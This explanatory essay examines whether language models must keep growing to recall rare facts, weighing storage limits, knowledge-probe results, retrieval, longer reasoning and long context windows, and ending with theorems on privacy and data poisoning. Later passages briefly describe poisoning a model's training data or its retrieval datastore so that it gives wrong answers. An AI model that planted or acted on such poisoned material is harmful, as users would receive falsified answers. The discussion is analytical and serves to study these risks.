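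Size may not be the main reason models guess when they should decline to answer. The later GPT models were also trained more on people's judgments of their answers. Kalai and colleagues' explanation applies to models of any size: developers score models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Developers can change how they reward abstention without changing the number of parameters. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison stops at GPT-4, so it provides little evidence about whether the models of 2026, which have had much more reinforcement learning, still guess when they should decline.

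### The dispute over further scaling

The developers who keep scaling can point to a long record of success. Carlini, who describes his own uncertainty as very wide, wonders whether someone who has shown a trend over six orders of magnitude has to defend extending it by three more, or whether the doubters have to explain why it should stop. He suspects that something will stop it but admits that he has no idea what. He had been wrong before, having thought until about 2021 that language models would never be useful as general tools. (He wrote this a week before joining Anthropic.)

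Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports the views of several prominent sceptics. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks models are now so large that progress will again depend on research, "just with big computers". LeCun doesn't believe scaling language models will produce human-level AI. His company, AMI Labs, is working on systems that learn a compressed picture of how the world behaves, partly by acting in it, without having to predict every word or pixel. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

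All of them are arguing about human-level intelligence, which is a different target from handling every context in language. Even if LeCun is right that a language model will never learn to drive in fifty hours, as a teenager can, larger models might still answer more questions about Turkish inheritance. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, makes a more relevant objection. He compares a language model to a net that more data and parameters can make denser, but which will always have some small holes. He worries that such a model can't invent anything truly new, but the comparison also fits rare facts, since a larger model may learn some that smaller ones missed and still miss others.

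In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) asks when further improvement stops being worth the money. He cites reports that small open models running on ordinary home computers come close to the best coding models of late 2025. He also retells a programmer's story about Fable, one of Anthropic's largest models, which built an elaborate testing system to make a two-line correction. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, which means it falls to an eighth after two years. Raffel suspects that a good-enough model could be "quite a lot smaller than current frontier models" and would rather see developers work on shrinking models.

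Raffel is probably right about requests as common as his examples, a small interface bug and a taco recipe. El-Mhamdi and colleagues are concerned with rare requests. A model could be good enough for nearly everybody's usual questions and still fail someone who needs a court rule that appears on two web pages. Whether that person needs a larger model depends on how many such facts there are and how much of a model's capacity each one takes up.

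## Rare facts and the storage limits of a model

A founding year takes up about nine bits, as Bojie Li calculates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). If a town could date from any year between 1500 and today, there are roughly 500 possibilities, and log₂ 500 ≈ 9. No amount of reasoning will reveal that the town of Eliot in Maine dates from 1810, so a model has to store those nine bits, look the year up or guess. (More institutions date from the twentieth century than from the sixteenth, which allows a small saving, but most of the nine bits remain.)

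Each additional founding year takes about nine more bits, so a list of such facts sets a minimum size for any model that stores them all. A skill such as long division must also have a minimum size, but nobody can calculate it, so developers who find better ways to teach the skill may keep fitting it into fewer parameters.

### From facts to parameters

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much information a parameter can hold by training models on made-up facts, which let them calculate exactly how much there was to learn. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter. John Morris and colleagues later found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. They used random strings, which have no patterns to learn, to separate memorized details from general patterns. Both results fall within the range of two to four bits used in earlier calculations.

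The minimum size then follows from

parameters ≥ facts × bits per fact / bits per parameter.

Storing the founding years of 100 million towns, schools, companies and clubs takes 900 million bits. That requires at least 450 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 250 million at 3.6, and either model would be very small by current standards.

A model with 10¹³ parameters could hold 2.2 trillion such facts even at 2 bits per parameter, or about 270 for every person alive. Public reference works probably contain far fewer. Li cites an estimate by Xingyu Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize all of Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia, if training covered each fact 100 times. Several open models have reached that size.

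Private facts could fill a much larger model. Storing a thousand nine-bit facts about each of eight billion people would take 7.2 × 10¹³ bits, or 36 trillion parameters at 2 bits per parameter. But most of those facts never appear in any training text, and a public chatbot shouldn't give them out.

Real models know far less than these limits allow. DeepSeek V4-Pro has room for over 350 billion founding years, yet it scored only 18% on the most obscure questions in Li's test. One reason is that facts compete for space with everything else in the training text. At 1 to 1.5 bits per letter, V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens contain 130 to 200 trillion bits, and its parameters could store only about 2 to 4% of that. (The share is higher if one allows for how much the web repeats itself.)

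Badhe and colleagues describe why models tend to lose rare facts. Each training example shifts the parameters slightly, and later examples of more common facts can undo the shift that a rare fact caused. A model also represents more features than it can keep fully separate, and the resulting interference mostly affects the rare ones. Larger models lose fewer rare facts, so extra parameters can help well before a model reaches its theoretical storage limit.

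### Accuracy and the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the training documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The count is crude, since only a third of the 300 relevant documents they read contained the answer, though another 27% contained something useful.

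Accuracy still closely followed the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000. People given the right Wikipedia page did best on the rare questions, so those questions weren't harder in themselves.

To check whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues chose 100 questions at each level of rarity and deleted all the documents relevant to them, about 30% of the training text. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on what was left. It did much worse than the original model on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. Accuracy on the rare questions could not fall much, because the original model had answered few of them correctly.

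The researchers also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on the rare questions. Among BLOOM models of different sizes, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Extending this trend to human accuracy gives over 10¹⁸ parameters. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example, which is a thousand times fewer. The estimate also depends on the choice of models and questions.

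Either figure would support the claim that models must grow by orders of magnitude, but neither is reliable. A model with 10¹⁸ parameters would be over five million times larger than the largest BLOOM model, so nearly all of the line is extrapolation. The human target is also unfair, because people could read the page while the model had to answer from memory.

Kandpal and colleagues then gave models the same advantage by adding a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer to each question. With the passage, models with at most 20 billion parameters no longer did worse on rare facts. In a more realistic version, a keyword search picked three paragraphs to add. Models did better at every level of rarity than they had with no added text, and the gain was largest for rare facts, although the search worked slightly less well for those.

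### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's study covers many more models and much larger ones. He assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Some are about the year a museum opened or the country a mountain is in. Others require a computer scientist's field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions but could hardly write difficult ones, so most of the harder questions came from Wikidata and databases of researchers.

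He sorted the questions into seven tiers by testing them on six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for instance, if the third model answers it and the second doesn't. The seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six answered. He then tested 201 models on the questions and fitted a line to the results of 93 open ones, which have between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters.

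| Tier | Example | Model that defines the tier | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
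| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Field of the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size unpublished | 7.7 |
| 7 | Country of Tadekho Hill | None | 2.2 |

The overall score is the average of the seven tiers. After Li removed 89 doubtful questions, the fitted line was

score in % = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions).

It predicts 72% for a model with one trillion parameters and 88% for one with ten trillion. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores among the 93 models.

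For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token, accounting for 67% of the variation against 41%. Part of that gap may arise because the number used per token varies so little between models. If facts are stored across all the experts, developers can add storage without adding much computation per token. Letting a model reason before it answered helped less, raising the score by 2.3 points on average and not at all in the hardest tier.

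### Why skills shrink and facts don't

Small models have improved so quickly on many tests that size can seem to matter less every year. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this improvement by density, which is the size a reference model would need to match a model's performance, divided by that model's actual size. A seven-billion-parameter model that performs like a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of two. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the densing law is based on 29 open models, among which density doubled about every 3.3 months. Li uses a doubling time of 3.5 months.

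If factual knowledge followed this law, a new model should score as well as one twice its size from 3.5 months earlier. Doubling the parameters adds about 4.5 points on Li's test, so scores at a fixed size should rise by 1.3 points a month. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% range of −0.04 to 0.33. Li concludes that facts don't compress the way skills do.

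Other tests support the distinction. At a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, a set of questions with short factual answers, rose by only 0.03 points a month.

Factual recall may have improved somewhat, though. A gain of 0.13 points a month comes to about four points over the whole period, nearly as much as doubling the parameters would add, and the upper end of the range comes to almost eleven. Li's data firmly rule out the very fast improvement seen on reasoning tests, but they don't rule out a slow improvement.

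A slow improvement would also be compatible with the theory. A nine-bit year takes at least nine bits to store, but models hold far fewer facts than their parameters allow, so better training could in principle teach them more without making them larger. The near-absence of a trend therefore reflects how developers have trained models so far, and it could change.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), two bloggers who replicated Li's study, object in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the Densing Law's inventors calibrated density with very small in-house models and didn't control for some obvious alternative explanations, such as developers spending more computation on training small models. The contrast between skills and facts would hold even if density grew more slowly than the law predicts. Li's own example, in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion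 one from 2023, requires density to double only once every eleven months.

### How far the test can be trusted

Li's choice of questions created part of the link between model size and correct answers. He dropped about 15% of the questions because a smaller model had answered correctly where a larger one had failed. Some of these were probably ambiguous, but others may have tested facts that the smaller model had happened to learn and the larger one had not. Keeping those would have weakened the link. Four of the six models used to sort the questions into tiers are from the Qwen family, so the tiers partly reflect what Alibaba put in its training text.

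Li checked his line by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its size from the others. The prediction was usually within a factor of two. This shows that no single model determines the result, but the check can't correct for the choice of questions, because every model answered the same selected set.

Questions that Li didn't select are a better check. On SimpleQA, size accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, but only ten open models in his set had published results, and their developers chose what to publish. Kandpal and colleagues had found a similarly tight relationship among the BLOOM models, using questions nobody had sorted by model size. Larger models therefore seem to know more rare facts, but the figure of 15.9 points is specific to Li's mix of questions. We can also infer little from it about users' requests, because the test gives questions about the capital of Norway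 and Tadekho Hill equal weight.

Refusals distort individual scores. In the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. Li thinks the newer model probably stores at least as many facts, but a refusal counts the same as a missing fact.

The two DeepSeek V4 models show how much factors other than size can affect the score. V4-Pro scored 60% when it answered immediately and 77% when it reasoned first. On the line, those scores correspond to 181 billion and 2.2 trillion parameters for the same model. The much smaller V4-Flash scored 75% without reasoning, compared with 69% for Kimi K2, a larger model trained on less text. This single comparison can't separate the effect of the text from other differences in training, but it shows that a smaller model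 can retain more facts than a larger one.

### Estimates for closed models

Li also used the line in reverse, to estimate the sizes of models whose developers keep that information secret. He puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, Claude Fable 5 at 3.5 trillion and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3 trillion. Each estimate could be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction, so the range for GPT-5.5 runs from 1.5 to 15 trillion. The uncertainty is greater above one trillion, because hardly any open models of that size were available for comparison. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would make a good test, since it should score about 79% if the line holds.

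The first version of the study, in April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that this estimate depended heavily on the scoring. Wrong answers lost points, but no tier's score could fall below zero, although the paper said it could. This floor helped small models, which guess a lot, and so made large models look even larger by comparison. When the bloggers removed the floor and 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion. They don't regard that as the true size either, and take the change as a sign that the method is unreliable.

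Li replied that he and his AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review, and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version no longer deducts points for wrong answers. The estimated ranges for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both include ten trillion, the figure from the 2022 argument, so the study can't show whether any developer has already reached it.

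The finding about time held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis adjusting for developer and model family, excluding the open models used to sort the questions, and using both scoring methods. In every version, the gain over time at a fixed model size stayed close to zero and far below what the Densing Law predicts.

### Whether size alone would cover the rest

Zipf's law offers a simple explanation for the straight line. On the imaginary advice line with 50,000 subjects, an operator who knows the 500 most common subjects can handle 60% of calls. An operator who knows 5,000 can handle 80%, and one who knows all 50,000 can handle every call. Each tenfold increase in knowledge adds 20 points. If the number of facts a model retains grows in proportion to its parameters, and it retains the most common ones first, its accuracy will also rise by equal steps with each tenfold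 increase in parameters.

If extended, Li's line reaches 100% at about 58 trillion parameters. It should flatten well before that, because the strongest models already get nearly everything right in the first five tiers and can improve only in the last two. GPT-5.5 scored 20% in the seventh tier. If a larger model matched that score and answered every question in the other six tiers correctly, its overall score would be 89%.

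If accuracy on the seventh tier rises 2.2 points with each tenfold increase in model size, raising it from 20% to 80% would take 27 such increases. Nobody could build a model that large, but accuracy may start to climb faster once models are larger. In Li's account, accuracy on each tier stays low until models reach a certain size, climbs quickly and then levels off. Accuracy on the sixth tier also looks nearly flat among open models, yet GPT-5.5 scored 67% there.

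The scores in the seventh tier are too noisy to settle this. SmolLM2, with 362 million parameters, scored 18% there, the same as V4-Pro, which has over four thousand times as many. SmolLM2 almost certainly stores fewer facts about obscure researchers, but a model gets half a point for naming the right field without any evidence, and it will sometimes guess correctly.

Some questions were in the seventh tier only because the answer key was wrong. When Li corrected five of the answers, all five questions moved down to the fifth tier, because models had already been giving the right answers. A larger model can't improve its score on a question with a wrong answer key unless it learns the wrong answer.

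How often a fact appears in the training text may matter more than how famous its subject is. For well-known institutions and places, the models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. Thousands of pages may name a famous bridge, but very few mention when it opened. Developers could therefore teach a model some rare facts by repeating them more often in the training text, without enlarging the model, though each fact would still take up a few bits of storage.

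People with common names are harder for models to recognize. Li found that models recognized 45% of computer scientists with distinctive names, but only 23% of similarly cited ones with common East Asian names. A larger model might learn about more of the researchers called Liu Yang, but it would still need context from the conversation to identify the one the user meant.

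## Handling more contexts without a larger model

A model of fixed size can handle more contexts by looking up facts when a question arrives, reasoning for longer before it answers, reading a long record of the user's work, or continuing to learn while people use it. For example, it can look up one particular Liu Yang without having memorized every researcher of that name. How many parameters these methods save depends on what the model lacks. Looking things up supplies missing facts, while longer reasoning only makes better use of what the model already has.

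### Looking things up

Kandpal and colleagues' small models no longer did poorly on rare facts once they were given a passage containing the answer, but a system in public use has to find that passage among billions. Developers usually prepare for this in advance by cutting a large collection of documents, called the datastore, into passages of perhaps 256 words. A small neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When someone asks a question, the encoder turns it into a list too, a search program finds the passages with the closest lists, and the language model reads them before it answers.

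*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) tested retrieval from 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. When given the three best passages for each question, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 improved from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 26.6% to 34.6% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Even with less than a tenth of the datastore, it beat the 13-billion-parameter version that had no datastore. But on the MMLU exam, the datastore raised its score by only 3.5 points and didn't lift smaller models above larger ones.

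Shao and colleagues suspected that their datastore lacked suitable textbooks, and later work supports them. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) removed most of the web pages and added educational texts, leaving 380 billion words, about a third as much text as in Shao's datastore. With this smaller datastore, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of the exam. It also improved from 46.9% to 55.9% on competition mathematics, so documents can apparently supply methods as well as facts.

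A language model can partly make up for having fewer parameters by searching more documents. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) let Qwen3 models of several sizes search between one and twelve portions of a web collection, each with about 22 million documents. On the Natural Questions benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 32.3% of questions exactly right with two portions, while the 8-billion model answered 30.2% with one. With all twelve, the 4-billion model reached 34.9%, ahead of the 14-billion model with one portion, at 32.5%. Size still helped, since the 14-billion model reached 37.7% with all twelve. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, needed about six portions to match the next size up.

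Most of the improvement came from the first few portions. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, report that the gains flattened even faster in models they trained themselves, which had between 30 million and 3 billion parameters. A datastore with one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest improvement they saw in the probability of the right answer. This result can't hold for every rare fact, because three billion random tokens of web text will seldom include a particular court's rules.

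Singh and colleagues also filled datastores with text that the models had already seen in training. Retrieval kept 72–92% of its benefit, so most of its value came from supplying text that the models had been trained on but had not retained or could not recall. Larger models answered correctly from the retrieved passages more often than small ones did, so a very small model with a very large datastore is a poor combination.

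The main failure is in the search. Shao and colleagues used a program that knew the right answers to choose from 500 passages per question. The model did clearly better with those choices than with a realistic ranking program's, so the right passages were often in the datastore but didn't reach the model. A larger datastore is more likely to contain a rare fact, but it also contains more passages that look relevant and aren't. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (2025) finds that this type of search becomes less accurate as the datastore grows.

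### Reasoning for longer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each token it writes adds computation without adding parameters. A program can also have the model attempt a problem many times and use a second model to choose the best attempt. Developers are raising the limits on output length. Google's Gemini 4 Argon can write a million tokens in one output, up from a limit of 64,000, according to Eastern Eye's *Google is giving its newest AI model a million-token memory*.

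Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, measured how far such methods can replace size. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 a set of 500 competition mathematics problems and compared it with a model about 14 times as large that answered straight away. To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total computation, including training. Writing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so if the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can spend

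M + 3 × (M − 1) × (training tokens / tokens written in use)

times as much computation on each answer. For M = 14, a model that writes only 0.16 tokens in use for every token it trained on can spend about 258 times as much. If it writes 22 tokens for every training token, as a popular chatbot might, the factor falls to about 16.

The smaller model with extra computation generally did better than the larger one on easy and medium problems, especially when the models were lightly used. On the hardest problems, the extra computation helped very little, and the larger model did better. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected the model to already have the necessary knowledge and to struggle mainly with drawing conclusions from it.

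Some facts, such as founding years, can't be worked out from anything else. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, point out that more computation by a fixed model can't add any information about such facts. They tested 14 reasoning models without access to search. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. When GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by over 15 percentage points. With longer reasoning, models often guessed at questions they had previously declined to answer. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, such questions accounted for 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA.

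Reasoning before answering can recover facts a model has stored but can't immediately produce. A model may answer correctly that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band first played there. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They showed each model the article up to the point where the fact appears, and counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied it correctly. By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they couldn't recall 25–33%. Across the study, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly.

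*Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes two explanations. One is that the extra tokens give the model more computation regardless of their content. The other is that writing down related facts makes the correct fact easier to recall.

If Calderon and colleagues are right, some facts that models seem not to have stored are ones they stored but failed to recall. In the strongest models, rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall was often over 25 points. That weakens the case for adding parameters. But the facts tested came from Wikipedia, which is among the sources developers are most likely to train on. Models probably store a much smaller share of facts that appear on two obscure web pages. In Li's test, reasoning didn't help with the most obscure questions. Zhao and colleagues found that some reasoning can be better than none,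 but that adding more soon stops helping.

### Months of work in one input

A new employee needs months to learn how a firm really works, and little of what they learn is in any public datastore. A model with a long enough context window could read a record of those months.

Epoch AI estimates that the record would grow by roughly 100,000 tokens a day. Reading the equivalent of three research papers adds about 30,000 tokens, and six hours of thought at speaking speed, 125 words a minute, adds 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. The table extends this to a 40-year career, counting 360 days a year as Epoch AI does, and shows what Google would charge for its model Gemini 4 Neon to read the record once at $3 per million tokens.

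| Period | Tokens | Windows of one million tokens | Price of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 100,000 | 0.1 | $0.30 |
| Month | 3 million | 3 | $9 |
| Year | 36 million | 36 | $108 |
| Career | 1.44 billion | 1,440 | $4,320 |

Neon has a window of one million tokens for input and output together, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*, so it holds at most ten days of this record. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) presents a model with a window of four million tokens, which would hold forty days. Meta claims ten million for Llama 4 Scout, but AI Central's *The million token models* cites independent tests in which the model's recall got worse beyond one million. Even if a day took half as many tokens as estimated, each window would hold only twice as many days, which is still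 less than a year.

A written record also leaves out whatever the employee learned by watching. Adding two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each, would fill a million-token context window in 33 minutes.

Epoch AI wrote that context windows had been growing thirtyfold a year. At that rate, they would grow from one million tokens to a year's record in little more than a year. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a million-token window when Epoch AI made that estimate, and Neon's window is no longer than that. Cost is one obstacle, and Google DeepMind held back a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of it. The model also has to process the record again for each new request, which it doesn't have to do for knowledge in its parameters. Providers reduce the price by saving part of the calculation and reusing it, and Google charges 95% less for input saved this way. Even so, a year's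 record would cost $5.40 per request at Neon's rates, if it fitted in the window.

A model can't always use the information in its context window. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR v2, a test of recall, with a million tokens of input, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. Subquadratic reports that its model scored 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, which mostly tests finding information, but only 68% on LongBench v2, which tests reasoning about long documents. Both companies were reporting on their own products. Models can also lose track of what they are doing in longer tasks. Epoch AI describes a simulated vending-machine business in which models sometimes "derail" and lose large sums well before their windows are full. Chatbot users see a milder version of this when a model keeps returning to an early mistake and they have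 to start a new chat.

### Learning after deployment

A developer could instead keep training the model on what happens in use, so that its parameters absorb the new experience. This avoids rereading a long record but saves no storage. At the earlier estimate of 1 to 1.5 bits per letter, a year's record of 36 million tokens contains 144 to 216 million bits, which would take 72 to 108 million parameters to store in full at two bits each. That is very little for one user, but storing the records of a million users in one shared model would take 72 to 108 trillion parameters, well over the 10¹³ in the 2022 argument. The model wouldn't need every detail, and people forget most of theirs. New training can also overwrite old knowledge, particularly of rare facts.

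The method that needs less compute keeps the parameters fixed and saves what the model has written about its experience. ARC-AGI-3 tests something like this within a game. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The harness that connects the model to the games also determines how much of its own past the model can read.

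OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of truncating it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

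The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize ran Astra on its standard harness, where the model chooses which notes to carry forward, and on another that uses OpenAI's context management. The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different reasoning settings, so the rows below, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, are a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
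|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The parameters were the same throughout, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses, so the surrounding system made the difference. At maximum effort, the run with the better memory also cost a third less. Claude Opus 5 may show the same pattern. Strands Agents claims that its open-source harness scores 99.95% with a model that otherwise gets 30.16%.

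The model itself still matters, even with better memory. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, so it's unclear whether extra parameters explain the gap.

The games show that a model can handle an unfamiliar situation by learning about it on the spot, without more parameters. But the games require almost no specific knowledge, and their rules never change. An assistant that works for a law firm for a year would have to summarize its history repeatedly, and might lose a detail that matters for a later case.

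### What moving information out of the model changes

El-Mhamdi and colleagues have a strong reply to much of this. Description length counts everything a system uses, so a small model with a huge datastore is still one large program, and moving facts into the datastore doesn't reduce the total number of bits.

For facts that can't be worked out, the reply is correct, and the numbers are even close to theirs. At six to nine bits per word, Lyu and colleagues' datastore contains 2.3 to 3.4 × 10¹² bits, far more than the 1.3 × 10¹¹ that their 8-billion-parameter model takes up at 16 bits per parameter. Shao and colleagues' datastore comes to between 5.8 and 8.6 × 10¹² bits, just short of 10¹³. (Neither figure is a minimum. Web text is repetitive, and a smaller collection might do as well.)

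The reply is weaker for skills, because longer reasoning adds time, which description length doesn't include. It is also weaker for the user's own circumstances. A record of somebody's work contains many bits, but the user supplies them when they are needed, so the developer doesn't have to store everyone's circumstances in advance.

The 2022 argument's conclusion is also about parameters, not total bits. Its security premise concerns the numbers that training estimates by averaging over many people's data, and the text in a datastore isn't estimated that way. Where the bits are stored therefore matters, even if their number stays the same.

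Adding text to a datastore takes much less computation than training a model on it. Shao and colleagues' encoder has 177 million parameters and reads each passage once, which takes about 120 times less computation than training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text. Searching also takes little computation. Ning and colleagues estimate that searching one portion of their collection takes about 7 million operations, compared with 1.7 trillion for their smallest model to process the passages and write an answer. Memory is the larger constraint. Lyu and colleagues need 456 gigabytes of working memory to search their datastore in under a second, and they put the requirement for Shao and colleagues' datastore at over 12 terabytes.

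Corrections are also easier. If Turkey changes its inheritance law, an editor can replace the page and the system can cite the new version. Singh and colleagues note that knowledge in parameters is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source.

Deleting a document from a datastore is equally simple, but it only removes the information if the model didn't also learn it in training. The only sure way to remove a document's influence from the parameters is to retrain the model without it, as Kandpal and colleagues did for their experiment.

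A datastore also allows access to vary by user. A hospital's search program can skip files that an employee isn't allowed to see, whereas a model trained on all the files has the same parameters for everyone and might reveal their contents to anyone. But anyone who can add a document to the datastore may be able to make the model give wrong answers.

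## The proofs that larger models are harder to secure

A poisoned document in a datastore can mislead a model only until somebody deletes it, but poisoned training data changes the model's parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that any training method that resists poisoning or keeps people's data private must lose accuracy, and that larger models lose more. Their two supporting theorems, both about averages, are correct. But the accuracy lost to privacy grows more slowly with model size than the paper claims, and the poisoning theorem depends on size only because of an added assumption.

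### Training as repeated averaging

Suppose N people supply the training text for a model with d parameters. For each person, the changes to the parameters that would best fit their text form a list of d numbers, called a vector. Each training step moves the parameters by the average of these N vectors.

Anyone who controls one vector can influence the average, and the average reveals something about each vector. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore reduce secure training to the simpler problem of how accurately a program can estimate the average of N vectors if it has to hide each person's contribution, or if some contributors are lying.

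The reduction uses a very simple learning task, in which each person's loss is the squared distance between the parameters and a fixed vector belonging to that person. The best parameters are then exactly the average of those vectors, so a method that could secure every learning task would have to estimate averages securely. This inference is valid, but it only rules out a method that works for every task. Training a language model could be easier to secure than the worst case.

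A poisoner usually supplies text rather than vectors. The paper cites a proof that for linear and logistic regression, two simple kinds of model, a poisoner can design data that does as much harm as any false vector. The proof assumes convexity, which roughly means that the loss has only one low point, and neural networks don't meet this condition.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of a calculation. Let x be the contributions of all N people, x₋ₙ the same contributions without person n's, and M a procedure that involves some randomness, such as a training run. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every x, every person n and every set S of possible results,

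P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x₋ₙ) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding a person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a very small allowance δ. The factor e^ε is 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 at ε = 1. At ε = 14, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite as Apple's setting in iOS 10, it is 1.2 million, so there is hardly any guarantee.

The definition conflicts with memorizing rare facts. Suppose only one person's data mentions a certain birthday, and a model trained without that data would guess the date correctly one time in 365. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a model trained with the data can be right at most 2.7 times as often, or 0.7% of the time. If five people's data mention the birthday, the limit rises to 41%, and with six there is no limit. A private model can therefore learn a fact that appears in several people's data, but not one that appears in only one person's. If accuracy requires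 memorizing facts that appear once, as Feldman's theory suggests, accuracy and privacy conflict at any model size.

### The cost of privacy

The usual way to make an average private is to add random noise to it. If each person's vector has length at most Δ, one person can move the average by roughly Δ/N. The noise must hide a shift of that size in any direction, so the program must add noise of about that size to each of the d numbers. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which is about √d times the noise in one number.

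Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper states that no private method can do fundamentally better on every input. For any (ε, δ)-differentially private M, there is some x for which

average of ‖M(x) − x̄‖² ≥ C × σ(ε, δ) × d × Δ² / (N² × (log 2d)⁴).

Here x̄ is the true average, ‖M(x) − x̄‖ is the distance between the estimate and that average, C is an unspecified constant, and σ(ε, δ) is a factor that grows as the privacy requirement gets stricter.

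El-Mhamdi and colleagues then assume that Δ grows as √d, which is reasonable if each of the d numbers stays about the same size. Apart from logarithms and the privacy factor, the right-hand side becomes d²/N². They conclude that accuracy requires far more users than parameters, which is impossible for a model with trillions of parameters.

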